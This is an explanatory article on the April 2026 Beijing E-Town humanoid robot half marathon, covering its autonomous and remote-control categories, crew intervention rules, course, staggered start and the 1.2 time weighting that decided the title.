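# Autonomy, remote control and race rules at the April 2026 Beijing humanoid robot half marathon

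## The April 2026 race and the two ways of steering a robot

The 2026 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half-Marathon was a 21.0975 km road race for two-legged robots, held on 19 April 2026 in Beijing E-Town (the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area), an industrial district in the south-east of the city. The district hosted it alongside a half-marathon for people, who followed the same route in a separate lane. 李, 陶 and 陈 (2026) reported in the newspaper Global Times that the two races had more than 12,000 human runners and over 100 robot teams.

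Each team entered one of two categories. In autonomous navigation, the robot's software sets its path and speed using the robot's own sensors. In remote control, also called teleoperation, a person sends steering and speed commands while the robot's software keeps it balanced. Both categories shared a single ranking.

The organisers declared the Monkey King team's autonomous Lightning, a running robot made by the Chinese smartphone company Honor, champion in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The Jueying Chitu team's remote-controlled Lightning had recorded 48:19, but the scoring added a fifth to remote-controlled times. Several teams ran a Lightning, which English-language reports also call "Flash" or "Shandian". Both times beat the human world record of 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon the month before. The fastest man in E-Town that morning, Zhao Haijie, finished in 1:07:47,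 according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026).

### Balance and navigation

A running robot has to stay upright and navigate the course. Staying upright is hard on two legs because both feet leave the ground between steps, and the next foot has to land where it can stop the body from falling. Navigating means following the road, turning corners and passing slower robots. Software does the balancing in both categories, which differ in whether the robot's software or a person does the navigating.

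Engineers commonly build this division into the robot. *Chasing Autonomy* (Olkin, Compton and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomous robots as stacks of layers in which each layer sends commands to the one below, and the layer that moves the legs typically receives a velocity. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. The team entered a Unitree G1, a humanoid that anyone can buy, in track races in Beijing in August 2026. The part of their system that detects the track sends only two numbers to the part that controls running, a forward speed *v* in metres per second and a turning rate *ω* in radians per second. The running part is a locomotion policy, a controller that engineers train by trial and error in simulation to turn these commands into joint movements.

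One bend in the road is enough to show what this means. Suppose that the road turns left through a right angle, along an arc with a radius *R* of 20 metres, and that a robot arrives at 5 metres per second. (The figures are invented, though of a realistic size.) To follow the arc it must turn at

*ω* = *v* / *R* = 5 / 20 = 0.25 radians per second,

or about 14 degrees per second, and at that rate a right angle takes a little over six seconds. So at the start of the bend the command has to change from (5, 0) to (5, 0.25), and at the end it has to change back.

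Under remote control, a person sees the bend and pushes a stick to the left. Under autonomous navigation, a camera or laser scanner detects the edges of the lane, and software plans a path and produces roughly the same 0.25. After that, both methods work the same way. The policy of Inami and colleagues sends new targets to the robot's 29 joints fifty times a second, so a similar policy would send about 300 sets of targets during this bend. It would also have to lean the body about 7 degrees into the turn and recover from any bump in the asphalt. A human operator could not do this by hand and does not have to, because the policy does it under remote control too.

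The same policy can therefore take commands from a person or a program. Inami and colleagues tuned theirs with manual commands and connected the vision system only afterwards. Olkin and colleagues trained a running controller for the G1 to follow either a joystick or a planning program. In some of their outdoor runs, a person set the forward speed by remote while software held the robot's heading and sideways position, so those runs fall between the race's two categories. In another test, a planner with a laser scanner steered the robot around obstacles at about 2 metres per second. Both papers concern the G1, and Honor may have arranged Lightning's software differently, but a remote-control category like Beijing's requires some similar division of work between the operator and the robot's software.

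Each job can fail on its own. If the command doesn't change at a bend, the robot keeps its balance and runs straight into the barrier. If the command is right but the policy can't manage the turn at that speed, the robot falls. But a bad command can also make a robot fall. Before a 400-metre semifinal, Inami and colleagues noticed that their robot's lane detection looked abnormal, but they had no time to correct it. The robot set off diagonally across its lane and fell about five seconds after the start. They recorded no log of the run and could not identify the cause, but the sequence suggests that a navigation error led to a loss of balance. A fall alone is therefore weak evidence of which job failed, and even weaker evidence of whether a person was steering.

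"Autonomous" here describes only the steering. Xinhua published photographs from the April race of engineers changing the batteries of robots in the autonomous category. Such physical help from the crew is human intervention, which the rules covered separately.

### The 2025 race

The organisers had reason to draw the distinction, because people did nearly all of the navigating in the first edition. Strong winds postponed that race to 19 April 2025. It covered the same distance, from Nanhaizi Park to an industrial park beside Tongming Lake. The route had six left turns and eight right turns of at least 90 degrees, according to the state broadcaster CCTV in 环球网's *人形机器人挑战“半马” 冠军靠什么赢得比赛?* (2025).

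Sources differ on the size of the field. The Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) and an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025) give 20 teams. Reuters' *China pits humanoid robots against humans in half-marathon* (2025) and Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) give 21 robots. Perhaps the first two counted teams and the others counted machines. Bloomberg's reporter also wrote of "two dozen teams" at the start, so the counts were evidently imprecise.

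Six teams finished, according to 尹 (2025) in *机器人闯进“半马”赛道*, a China Youth Daily report. Bloomberg counted four within a four-hour limit, which is compatible with six if the other two finished later. One team changed robots five times and had a result of 5:27:19.

The winner was Tiangong Ultra, a robot 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 55 kg, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center. It finished in 2:40:42, averaging just under 8 km/h, which is a jogging pace. The 2026 champion averaged about 25 km/h. Tiangong Ultra did not find its own way either. Bloomberg reported that a man with a signalling device on his lower back ran ahead of it, and the robot followed his movements. Nobody held a joystick, and the robot must have used some sensing of its own to follow the signal, but the man did the navigating, in the terms used above, because he set the path and the pace by running them.

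Most of the other robots had operators running beside them with joysticks, and a few were on leashes. *World's first humanoid robot half-marathon held in Beijing* (Du, 2025) described crews of three per robot, made up of engineers, controllers or pacers. Reuters reported that some of them had to hold their machines up. One robot hit a railing after a few metres, and its operator fell over as well. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) said that most of the 2025 robots could hardly move independently and that operators had to guide them for the whole race.

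The 2025 rules did not discourage this. The Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town* (2025), the notice that opened registration, allowed manual remote control, semi-autonomous control and fully autonomous control. A later official explanation, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025), added that robots could "follow along", which covers what Tiangong Ultra did. All these methods competed on equal terms, since a team's result depended on its time and on how often it changed robots. A team that relied on a half-tested navigation system risked a crash without gaining any time. Unsurprisingly, the share of autonomous teams in 2025 was almost negligible, according to the organising committee's figures in the Global Times report.

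The rules on batteries and replacement robots are harder to establish because the organisers kept revising them until shortly before the start. The March notice allowed teams to change batteries or run several robots as a relay, with a ten-minute penalty for each change of robot. Two days before the race, CGTN's *New rules defined for world's 1st humanoid robot half-marathon* (2025) mentioned a further penalty for changing a battery away from a supply station. On race day, CCTV reported what it called the final version. The clock kept running during a battery change, but there was no separate penalty, wherever the crew made the change. The penalty for changing robots was at least ten minutes and rose with the number of changes. Du, however, reported a ten-minute penalty for each battery change.

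The results favour CCTV's version. Tiangong Ultra's crew changed its batteries three times and never replaced the robot. CCTV's reporter saw it heading for the finish after 2 hours and 38 minutes, and its official result was 2:40:42, so that time cannot include half an hour of penalties. Bloomberg reported that a team from Noetix Robotics used three substitute robots and received more than an hour of penalty time, whereas a flat ten minutes for each would have added only thirty minutes. The team's robot crossed the line third but ranked fourth, and the team complained that the organisers had changed the rule to its disadvantage. Wang Guolin, deputy head of the race's robot group, had told CGTN beforehand that the first robot to finish might not rank first. The adjustment changed only a minor place in 2025, but it decided the championship a year later.

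### Why the organisers changed the rules

After the first race, Alan Fern, a professor of computer science and robotics at Oregon State University, told Reuters that the software that lets humanoids run was more than five years old. He thought that such displays revealed little about useful work or "any type of basic intelligence". This is a strong objection to a race in which people steer the robots, because such a race tests legs, motors and batteries but barely tests the robots' perception. The objection is weaker for a race in which robots find their own way, though following a closed lane for 21 km is still quite different from useful work.

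The organisers gave a similar explanation. At a press conference on 25 December 2025, a deputy director of the committee that manages E-Town said the new race would test how robots adapt and make decisions in an open setting, and would push them from "remote control" to "autonomy". 孙 (2025), who covered the conference for Science and Technology Daily in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, reported the two categories and the time adjustment as ways to do this. Liang Liang, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, later told Xinhua that the adjustment was meant to encourage research on autonomous navigation, which humanoid robots would need to be useful in daily life. Another organiser, whom 李 (2026) quoted without naming, said the 2025 race had proved that robots could run a marathon, and the 2026 race encouraged them to run it by themselves.

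The people who said this have a district to promote. The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) announced that the winning team would receive industrial orders worth more than a million yuan, and a robot that needs someone with a joystick beside it is a poor advertisement for the local industry. But the commercial and technical motives both favour autonomy here, and the rules fit the stated aim. The organisers penalised remote control rather than banning it, presumably because a ban would have shut out many of the teams they wanted to attract. They also stopped operators from running alongside the robots with joysticks. Remote operators had to follow in vehicles and stay in them unless they had a pressing reason to get out.

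## Who could enter and what human crews could do

The organisers' three principles for entry were that a robot be humanoid (人形), two-legged (双足) and moving under its own power (自主行进). *跑得真快!”50分26秒,“闪电”夺冠!* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a People's Daily report from race day, lists these principles and a height range of 75 to 180 cm.

The third principle must mean that the robot's own motors carry it along the road, with nobody pushing or towing it, because remote-controlled robots had to meet it too. The literal translation, "autonomous travel", could suggest that every entrant steered itself, since 自主 is also the word for "autonomous" in 自主导航 (autonomous navigation).

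The two-legged requirement kept some machines at the event out of the race. Li (2026), reporting for the news site Huanqiu, described D1, a modular robot on wheeled legs that ran as a pacemaker for the cut-off time and did not compete. The requirement that entrants be humanoid seems to have been looser. One entrant that Li described, the 破风者RX, has only twelve joint motors, all of a type that its maker already used in four-legged robots. Robot legs commonly have six motors each, so this robot probably had no powered arms. The Unitree G1, by comparison, has 29 joints.

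The upper height limit is 1.8 metres, the height of Tiangong Ultra, which won in 2025. Press coverage mentioned an entrant 73 cm tall, two centimetres under the minimum. Perhaps someone measured it differently, or the organisers made an exception. It was ranked with robots more than twice its height, so being short gave it no advantage.

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) lists two further conditions. One was that every robot had to be an independent, integrated unit, a phrase the notice does not define. This presumably excluded robots that drew power through a cable or leaned on a wheeled frame. It is less clear whether it excluded computing outside the body. Remote-controlled robots take commands over a radio link, so the condition cannot have banned all outside signals, and a team might have wanted to run its path planning on a computer in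 a vehicle behind the robot. Nobody would then be steering the robot, but it would still depend on an outside computer to navigate.

The other condition was that no entity could enter more than three teams with the same model. The limit applied to each entrant separately, so a university could race a model that the manufacturer was also racing. When registration closed on 10 March, over 100 teams had applied, with more than 300 robots from 26 brands. That is about four teams per brand and three robots per team, and many of the extra robots were presumably backups.

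The limit also let a company enter both categories. The Xinmin Evening News (2026) followed Banxing Technology (半醒科技), a small Shanghai firm with one remote-controlled team and one autonomous team. In the qualifying race a few days before the half marathon, the remote-controlled robot placed 42nd. The autonomous robot, which the engineers had not managed to tune properly, did not finish and placed 89th.

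Teams could enter without having built their own robot. The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) announced a development centre of more than 10,000 square metres in E-Town, where teams could use shared robots, free workspace and cheap computing power. The organisers also planned two training camps, in January and February (Yang, 2025, *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon*, China Daily).

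### The two categories

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), an account from race day, divided the contestants into "fully autonomous robots and remotely controlled ones". 环球网 reported that the autonomous robots handled their own perception, path planning and movement decisions.

Neither description makes clear how to classify mixed cases, such as the outdoor runs by Olkin and colleagues in which a person set only the speed. The 2025 rules listed semi-autonomous control as a separate method, but in 2026 teams had to choose between two categories. The word "fully" suggests that a robot belonged under remote control if a person set its speed. So does the Beijing Municipal Government's December announcement, which said the time adjustment would apply to teams finishing with "non-autonomous assistance".

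In that phrase, though, "assistance" must mean help with navigation. Read literally, it would also cover an engineer changing a battery, but the autonomous category permitted some physical help. The published descriptions also leave unclear what happened to a team that started in the autonomous category and took over the controls when its software failed to navigate. Moving the team to the remote-control category would be the natural response, but the organisers may have disqualified it instead.

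### Operators in vehicles

According to 孙, the rule that moved remote operators into vehicles stopped anyone from following the robots on foot. That presumably also ruled out a human guide like the one who ran ahead of Tiangong Ultra.

The faster teams would have needed vehicles in any case, since nobody can run beside a machine at 25 km/h for most of an hour. Track racing had the same problem. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the athletics manager, Chen Bin, told the Beijing News (2026) that operators with remote controls had followed the robots a year earlier but could no longer keep up.

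The Xinmin Evening News described the job from inside a vehicle. Three Banxing engineers waited until just before the start to take their robot down from its hoist, because it used power even when standing still. A referee called out "remote control 42" and the team's name, which means "Boarding Pass", and counted down from five. Liu Fuqiang, Banxing's chief technology officer, then pressed the forward trigger on a handheld controller.

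The robot ran at a preset speed of 4 metres per second. The engineers rode behind it with their fingers over the keys and watched the controller's screen, which showed the battery level and joint temperatures. They had set the robot to cut its motors' force above 120°C to protect them. When one leg weakened and the body began to lean, they reduced the speed to 3.6 metres per second, and the temperature came under control.

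Operators paid much of their attention to the robot's condition. Teams with autonomous robots also have to worry about hot joints, but if their engineers slow the robot down remotely, they are setting its speed. On a strict reading of "fully autonomous", the robot's software would have to detect the heat and slow the robot down without human help.

### When a crew could touch the robot

Li reported that the autonomous category allowed human intervention in only four situations, but did not list them. Another press account lists three situations: changing a battery, switching to a backup robot and dealing with a fall. It adds that no more than three crew members could intervene, and only after a referee had confirmed the need.

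The fourth situation remains unidentified. The official rulebook (竞赛规程) would identify it, but does not appear to be on the open web. The organisers may have distributed it through the messaging app WeChat, where the Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026) directs teams for the rules of the next race.

The fourth situation could be cooling. The Xinmin Evening News reported that crews sprayed refrigerant on their robots' joints at supply stations and wiped them down with wet cloths. None of the three named situations covers this, unless the referees treated it as part of a battery change. But the newspaper did not say which category these robots were in, and the fourth situation could equally be something rarer, such as removing a robot that blocked the lane.

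Battery changes were the most routine kind of help. Banxing's robot could run for only 3 or 4 km on a charge, so the crew changed its battery at almost every supply station, seven times in all. The engineers connected external power to keep the software running while they swapped the batteries. The clock kept running at the stations, so they worked quickly, and the first change took less than 20 seconds.

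Seven changes at that pace would take little more than two minutes. The robot started shortly after 7:50 and finished at 10:40, but the distance takes about 98 minutes at a steady 3.6 metres per second. The robot therefore lost more than an hour to slower running, longer stops or trouble that the newspaper did not describe.

The organisers had hoped for less physical help from human crews. In 2025 the Beijing Municipal Government had already advised teams to finish with one robot and no battery changes. For 2026 the deputy director who spoke at the December press conference promised stricter penalties for changing batteries on the track and for replacing robots. The aim, as Yang quoted it, was that robots should "not rely on constant human support". The same official presented both this and an end to human steering as progress towards autonomy, but they were separate aims, and the rules used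 penalty time to discourage physical help and the weighting coefficient to discourage steering.

### A robot that falls and runs on

An invented case shows how the two kinds of help differ. A robot in the autonomous category, running at 5 metres per second, has covered 12 km in 40 minutes when it steps badly on a manhole cover and falls. The referee confirms the fall. Three crew members take 90 seconds to stand the robot back up in its lane, facing the right way, and restart its running software. The robot then finds the lane by itself and runs the remaining 9.1 km at the same pace.

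The robot's net time is 40:00 + 1:30 + 30:20, or 1:11:50. It stays in the autonomous category, with a coefficient of 1.0, because the crew lifted it when it could not get up but no one chose its path or speed while it ran. If the lift had moved it to the remote-controlled category, the same run would count as 1:26:12.

A robot can therefore be autonomous or unaided without being both. A remote-controlled robot that stays on its feet and finishes on one battery needs no physical help, but someone steers it for 21 km. An autonomous robot, like those in Xinhua's photographs, may need a crew to change its batteries. The special prizes announced for 2026 also reflected this distinction, since they included one for endurance and another for perception.

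The separation is not perfect, because a crew that puts a robot back on its feet also decides where it stands and which way it faces. This hardly matters if the robot fell on a manhole cover in the middle of its lane. But if it fell because its software had steered it into a barrier, the crew corrects a navigation error by setting it down a metre to the left. A robot with poor navigation could get a long way through repeated rescues. The referee's confirmation does little to prevent this, since a fall counts whatever its cause. Lost time is a better deterrent, as each rescue in the example takes as long as running 450 metres.

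People could also help with navigation before the start. The organisers assigned each team a "butler", whose services included mapping the course, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. A robot with a stored map still has to work out where it is and choose its own speed and turns, so it fits the definition of autonomous navigation. It is less independent than a robot that runs without a map, but the category covered both.

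### Whether anyone was steering

A referee can see a fall or a battery change but cannot see a steering command sent by radio. The rule that put operators in vehicles made remote control harder to spot. In 2025 anyone at the roadside could see the joysticks. In 2026 spectators saw Banxing's robot run past at a constant speed with its engineers some way behind, and an autonomous robot with its crew in a vehicle would have looked much the same.

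An engineer holding a controller is weak evidence that a robot is being steered remotely. At the August games, most of the track races required robots to run autonomously after the start, but the Beijing News reported that an operator still gave each robot the command to go. Officials also used an intercom to tell operators when to stop their robots remotely after the finish, because a robot at sprinting speed could otherwise cause an accident. A half-marathon team has at least as good a reason to keep an emergency stop. A robot can therefore navigate autonomously while keeping a working radio link, and a referee would need to know which commands were sent over it.

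According to the Beijing Municipal Government, a judge followed each robot in a golf cart and recorded rule violations, battery changes and penalty time. Radio chips and pressure-sensitive mats recorded when robots passed the start, the checkpoints and the finish. The chips and mats can show that a robot covered the course and how long it took, but not where its commands came from. The judge might have noticed an operator working the controls if the cart was close enough to the crew's vehicle, but the duties described in the account do not include watching for that.

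For a stronger check, officials could have required teams to hand over a log of every command the robot received, or held the controllers themselves and left the crew with only a stop button. They could also have monitored radio traffic near the robot, though this would have been difficult with dozens of machines on the road. There is no public account of the organisers doing any of this in April. They may have done so without announcing it, since the rulebook is not public and the press took little interest in enforcement.

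Guinness World Records, an outside body, may have checked whether the robots were autonomous. *北京亦庄人形机器人半马全球招募正式启动*, a Beijing Daily (2026) report from August, said that the race had successfully applied for a Guinness World Record for the half-marathon with the most autonomous humanoid robots. The application should have included some evidence of autonomy, but the newspaper did not say what it was. It could have been anything from software logs to the organisers' own list of entries.

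In the government's example, a 60-minute run under remote control counts as 72 minutes, so a team that secretly steered its robot and passed it off as autonomous would gain 12 minutes. The team would also risk exposure, because several crew members would know, and a company that sells its navigation software could damage its reputation. Nothing in the published record suggests that any team cheated, but each robot's category is based mainly on what its team declared and what a referee could see from a golf cart.

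## The course, the separate lanes and the staggered start

The 2026 course started on Kechuang 17th Street, beside Tongming Lake, and finished in Nanhaizi Park. The 2025 race had run between the same two areas in the opposite direction. 孙 reported that the new route combined main city roads, a stretch used for an international car race, and parkland. The robots passed Robot World, Pawlonia Boulevard and the headquarters of the electronics company BOE, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* (Yang and Li, 2026) also mentions a tree-lined avenue, presumably Pawlonia Boulevard, and a park with milu deer.

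The car-racing stretch was probably among the easier parts of the course, at least between corners, because racing cars need wide, smooth asphalt. City streets have manhole covers and traffic islands, and park paths are usually narrower.

### Terrain and turns

The organisers counted more than ten types of terrain, including flat road, so the total is a poor measure of difficulty. The individual features are more informative because they make different demands on balance and navigation.

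The course had slopes of up to 8% and 100 metres of climbing in total, according to *Letter from China*, a Xinhua report (Zhou, 2026). On an 8% slope, the ground rises or falls 8 cm over a one-metre step. A robot that steps as if on level ground therefore lands its foot too early uphill and too late downhill, and its locomotion policy has to correct for this at every step.

Zhou wrote that the hills also tested energy efficiency, but they can't have used much energy. Lifting a robot of 55 kg, the weight of Tiangong Ultra in 2025, through 100 metres takes

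55 × 9.81 × 100 ≈ 54,000 joules,

or 15 watt-hours, which is roughly what a smartphone battery holds. Motor losses would increase this, but it would still be a small amount for a machine that runs for 21 km. The harder part is supplying the power quickly. At 5 metres per second up an 8% slope, the same robot rises 0.4 metres every second, and its legs must deliver about 215 watts more than on the flat. That heats joints that may already be close to their limit. The steepest parts must have been short, since 100 metres of climbing at 8% would take up only 1.25 km of road.

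Zhou counted 22 turns, some of them close to 90 degrees. Other press accounts give 20, but one that counts left and right turns separately lists 12 left and 10 right, which also makes 22. The 2025 figures offer a rough check. That route had six left turns and eight right turns, so a robot running it the other way would make two more left turns than right, as in the 2026 breakdown. The figure of 22 is therefore probably correct, and 20 may be rounded. The 2025 total of 14 included only turns of at least 90 degrees, so the new course did not necessarily have eight more sharp corners. Yang and Li report that the organisers added curves and slopes to make the course harder.

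Sharp bends become much more demanding as robots get faster. The sideways acceleration in a bend is *v*²/*R*, so it grows with the square of the speed. On the 20-metre arc in the earlier example, a robot at 5 metres per second leaned about 7 degrees. At 7 metres per second, the champion's average speed, the acceleration is

7² / 20 = 2.45 metres per second squared,

and the robot must lean about 14 degrees. Its feet also need twice as much sideways grip. If the surface can't provide it, the robot has to slow down before the bend.

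A descent makes slowing down harder. Suppose the robot has to slow from 7 to 5 metres per second over the last 20 metres before the bend. On level ground this takes a deceleration of 0.6 metres per second squared. On an 8% descent, gravity pulls the robot forward at almost 0.8, so its feet have to provide about 1.4, more than twice as much. The robot covers the 20 metres in little more than three seconds, so an operator or program that reacts a second late will send it into the bend too fast.

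Robots can learn unusual postures for cornering. At the August 2026 games, Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, told the Beijing News that the small robot Tiangong Omni took bends with its knees close to the ground and its arms held forward. It had learned this in simulation. However, it was running on an indoor track, with gentle bends and a uniform surface.

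The road in April was less uniform. According to the organisers, as reported by Li, it had manhole covers and alternating hard and soft surfaces. A metal cover can be more slippery than asphalt and may sit slightly above or below it. Navigation software could steer around a cover it recognised, but at running speed it is usually simpler for the policy to absorb the bump. Soft ground gives way under the foot and returns less of its push, so a policy tuned on asphalt has to cope with changes in how the ground responds.

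Wear is a further problem, because a robot with one-metre steps lands about 21,000 times over the distance. Many teams fitted their robots with running shoes that had carbon-fibre or composite soles, according to DIGITIMES's *China's humanoid robot half-marathon highlights rapid advances in autonomy and system integration* (2026). The shoes improved grip and reduced the vibration reaching the joints.

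Narrow passages mainly tested steering. At 7 metres per second, a robot whose heading is wrong by one degree drifts sideways about 12 cm every second. With half a metre to spare, it would touch the edge after four seconds without a correction. Remote-controlled robots faced this difficulty too, because an operator in a vehicle behind the robot has a poor angle for judging such a gap.

The course also included a traffic island with open road on both sides. The software has to choose one side and keep to it, because switching between two equally good paths could steer the robot into the island.

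### The same course in separate lanes

The organisers used "same course" both for people and robots, who followed the same route in separate lanes, and for autonomous and remote-controlled robots, which shared a lane. Barriers or landscaped green belts separated the people from the robots, as the Beijing Municipal Government had announced in December. Reporters for 环球网 saw the people running on one side and the robots on the other.

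Separating the robots from the 12,000 human runners removed the hardest obstacle from the navigation task. The software didn't have to predict when someone might stop for a drink or step sideways to pass, where a mistake at 25 km/h could injure somebody. The barrier also gave the robot a continuous edge, which a laser scanner can detect more easily than a painted line, although a green belt is less regular. The lane led to the finish without junctions, so the robot didn't have to choose a route.

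The robots still had to deal with one another, and according to press accounts, the rules called for overtaking on the left and a gap of five metres between robots. A robot running at 7 metres per second would close a five-metre gap to one running at 4 in 1.7 seconds. If it can't pass immediately, it has to slow to 4 metres per second before it comes within five metres. Braking at a moderate 0.6 metres per second squared, it gains another 7.5 metres on the slower robot, so it has to detect that robot and recognise that it is moving more slowly from at least 12.5 metres away.

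A faster robot also had to find room to pass, even though the lane was closed to the public. Each robot had a judge in a golf cart, and remote operators rode in vehicles too. Zhou mentions an operator trailing one of the Honor robots in a golf cart. If the carts used the robots' lane, a faster robot would normally reach the slower robot's cart first and have to pass that as well. The slower robot might also have stopped or fallen, with its crew standing around it.

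Zhou describes how a Tiangong Ultra passed another robot in the last 50 metres by swerving out and back in an S-shaped curve, and finished in 1 hour and 15 minutes. This is reasonable evidence of agility at speed. If the robot was in the autonomous category, its software also had to detect a moving obstacle, plan a way round it and return to the lane. But one pass doesn't show how reliably robots could do this, and most overtaking happened away from the cameras.

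Citing the Chinese state broadcaster, Jones (2026) reported in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* that a robot dressed as a traffic officer directed participants with arm gestures and a voice. It was presumably there for the spectators, since a robot in a lane with barriers doesn't need to read hand signals and the published accounts of the rules include no such requirement.

### One robot at a time

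The human and robot races began together, but the robots left one by one. The Beijing Municipal Government's announcement that people and robots would "start simultaneously" at 7:30 sounds like a mass start, as does Zhou's description of more than 100 robots crossing the line after the starting gun.

The Beijing Municipal Government says the robots started 30 seconds apart, while another press report says one minute. The government's figure better fits the start time of Banxing's "remote control 42", which had placed 42nd in the qualifying race and started shortly after 7:50. If the robots left in qualifying order from 7:30, the 42nd would have started at 7:50:30 with 30-second intervals and at 8:11 with one-minute intervals. The number may not have been a starting position, but the close match is probably not a coincidence.

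The timetable supports the same conclusion. The Beijing Municipal Government's registration notice for human runners, *Wanna Run with Robots?* (2026), gives the event's hours as 7:30 to 10:40. With one-minute intervals, the hundredth robot would have started at 9:09 and had 91 minutes to finish. That seems too short for the slower robots, if the same closing time applied to them.

If 100 robots start 30 seconds apart, the starts take 49 minutes and 30 seconds from first to last, and the last robot leaves at 8:19:30. The champion took 50:26. If it started near the front, it arrived in Nanhaizi Park just as the last robots were leaving Kechuang 17th Street.

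Because of the staggered start, the robots did not cross the finish line in order of speed. A robot that started first, at 7:30, and took 1 hour and 35 minutes would finish at 9:05, while one that started hundredth and took only an hour would finish at 9:19:30. The remote-controlled Lightning of the Jueying Chitu team ran the course 2 minutes and 7 seconds faster than the Monkey King team's, but starting five places further back would have been enough to make it arrive second. The organisers therefore used net time, which runs from a robot's own start to its own finish.

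When the Tiangong Ultra passed its rival in the last 50 metres, it did not necessarily gain a place. If it had started later than the other robot, it was already ahead on net time before the pass, and if it had started much earlier, it could still have been behind afterwards.

A mass start would have been worse for the robots, although a staggered start makes a race harder to follow. A hundred machines would have set off within a few metres of one another, blocking each other's sensors. Jones reported that one robot fell at the starting line. The 30 seconds between starts gave a crew some chance of moving it before the next robot came, whereas in a crowd it could have brought down several others.

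The interval alone could not keep the robots apart. A robot running at 7 metres per second that starts 30 seconds after one running at 4 is 120 metres behind and catches up in 40 seconds. Starting the faster robots first would prevent most such encounters, and Banxing's starting time suggests that the organisers used the qualifying order. That would have made navigation easier for the leading robots by leaving fewer slow machines in front of them.

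### Judges, chips and timing mats

Giving every robot its own judge took many golf carts, because few carts could have returned to the start to follow a second robot. The last robot started about 50 minutes after the first, and hardly any robot finished in less time than that, so almost the whole field was on the road at once.

The robots' timing chips were RFID (radio-frequency identification) tags, which transmit an identification number when they come near a reader, so the system could record when each robot crossed a mat. There were mats at the start, checkpoints, aid stations, exit points and finish.

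The checkpoints guard against shortcuts, since a robot that left the route would miss one. Mats at an aid station can show how long a robot stayed there, which officials can compare with the judge's note of a battery change. Mats at the exits presumably recorded robots that left the course, so that officials did not keep waiting for one that had retired. The timing may have been fully automatic, as the government described it, but a mat can't detect that one robot has blocked another, and the penalties still depended on the judges.

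### The night rehearsal

The organisers tested these arrangements a week earlier in a full simulation of the race, from the evening of 11 April until the early hours of 12 April. More than 70 teams, including four from abroad, ran the whole 21.0975 km under the race rules, on the main roads and the park sections, with robots from the two categories running side by side. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) lists route navigation, scheduling, equipment coordination and emergency response among the things tested. The simulation was the first time teams had run the full official distance at night.

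The night rehearsal let teams find faults on the real surface, and those with autonomous robots could check any map they had made of the route. But rehearsing in the dark was not ideal preparation for a race at half past seven in the morning. A laser scanner supplies its own light and works much the same at night, but a camera's image of a lane under street lamps is quite different from its image of a lane in sunshine with tree shadows across it. A team that relied on cameras could have rehearsed well and still met new problems on race day.

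The rehearsal also exposed a possible weakness in the judging. On some stretches the H1, a robot from the Chinese company Unitree, briefly ran faster than the electric vehicle accompanying it. The robot had reached 10 metres per second (36 km/h) in testing, which is faster than many golf carts can go. A judge who drops behind may still see a fall or a battery change, because the robot has to stop for those, but could miss a brief foul such as cutting in too closely after a pass.

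## How finishing times were weighted and penalised

The organisers ranked the robots by adjusted time, which they worked out from each robot's net time, its category and any penalties:

adjusted time = net time × weighting coefficient + penalty time.

The coefficient was 1.0 for autonomous navigation and 1.2 for remote control. Hu and colleagues gave this formula on race day, and it matches the one 孙 reported in December, when the organisers still described the 1.2 as provisional.

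The organisers added penalties after multiplying the net time, so a 15-minute penalty added 15 minutes in either category. If they had added it first, it would have added 18 minutes to a remote-controlled robot's time. Time lost on the road was part of the net time, so it was multiplied. If a crew needed 90 seconds to stand a fallen robot up, that added 90 seconds to an autonomous team's result and 108 seconds to a remote-controlled team's.

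### How the coefficient decided the title

The Jueying Chitu team's remote-controlled Lightning was the first robot to start as well as the first to finish. Its 48:19 is 2,899 seconds, and

2,899 × 1.2 = 3,478.8 seconds, or 57:59.

The Monkey King team's 50:26 counted in full and no more. The autonomous robot therefore won by 7 minutes and 33 seconds.

This assumes that neither robot had a penalty. Hu and colleagues put the remote-controlled robot's weighted time at about 57 minutes, which matches 57:59 with the seconds dropped and is too low to include even a one-minute penalty. The reporters may have done the multiplication themselves, but a penalty would only have put that robot further behind. The champion would have lost the title to it only with a penalty of more than seven and a half minutes, so the champion can't have used a backup robot, which carried a penalty at least twice that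 long.

Two more autonomous Lightnings took second and third place. Michigan Public's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record in Beijing* gives their times as about 51 and 53 minutes, and other press accounts give 50:56 and 53:01. Xinhua named the teams as Leiting Shandian and Xinghuo Liaoyuan. The four results without penalties are as follows.

| Team | Steering | Net time | Adjusted time |
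|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey King | autonomous | 50:26 | 50:26 |
| Leiting Shandian | autonomous | 50:56 | 50:56 |
| Xinghuo Liaoyuan | autonomous | 53:01 | 53:01 |
| Jueying Chitu | remote control | 48:19 | 57:59 |

The fastest robot on the road thus finished no higher than fourth. To tie for first, it would have needed a net time of about 42:02 (50:26 / 1.2), averaging 8.4 metres per second instead of 7.3.

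A much smaller coefficient would have produced the same champion. The autonomous robot's net time was 3,026 seconds and the remote-controlled robot's was 2,899, a ratio of about 1.044, so the autonomous robot would have won with any coefficient above that. The remote-controlled robot would have come second with a coefficient between 1.044 and 1.054, and third with one between 1.054 and 1.097. At 1.1 it would have missed third place by eight seconds.

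### Battery changes and backup robots

A crew could change a battery at a supply station without a penalty, although the clock kept running. Changing it anywhere else added penalty time. According to press accounts, a team could use at most two backup robots, with a penalty of 15 minutes for the first and 20 minutes for the second. These figures have not been confirmed against the rulebook.

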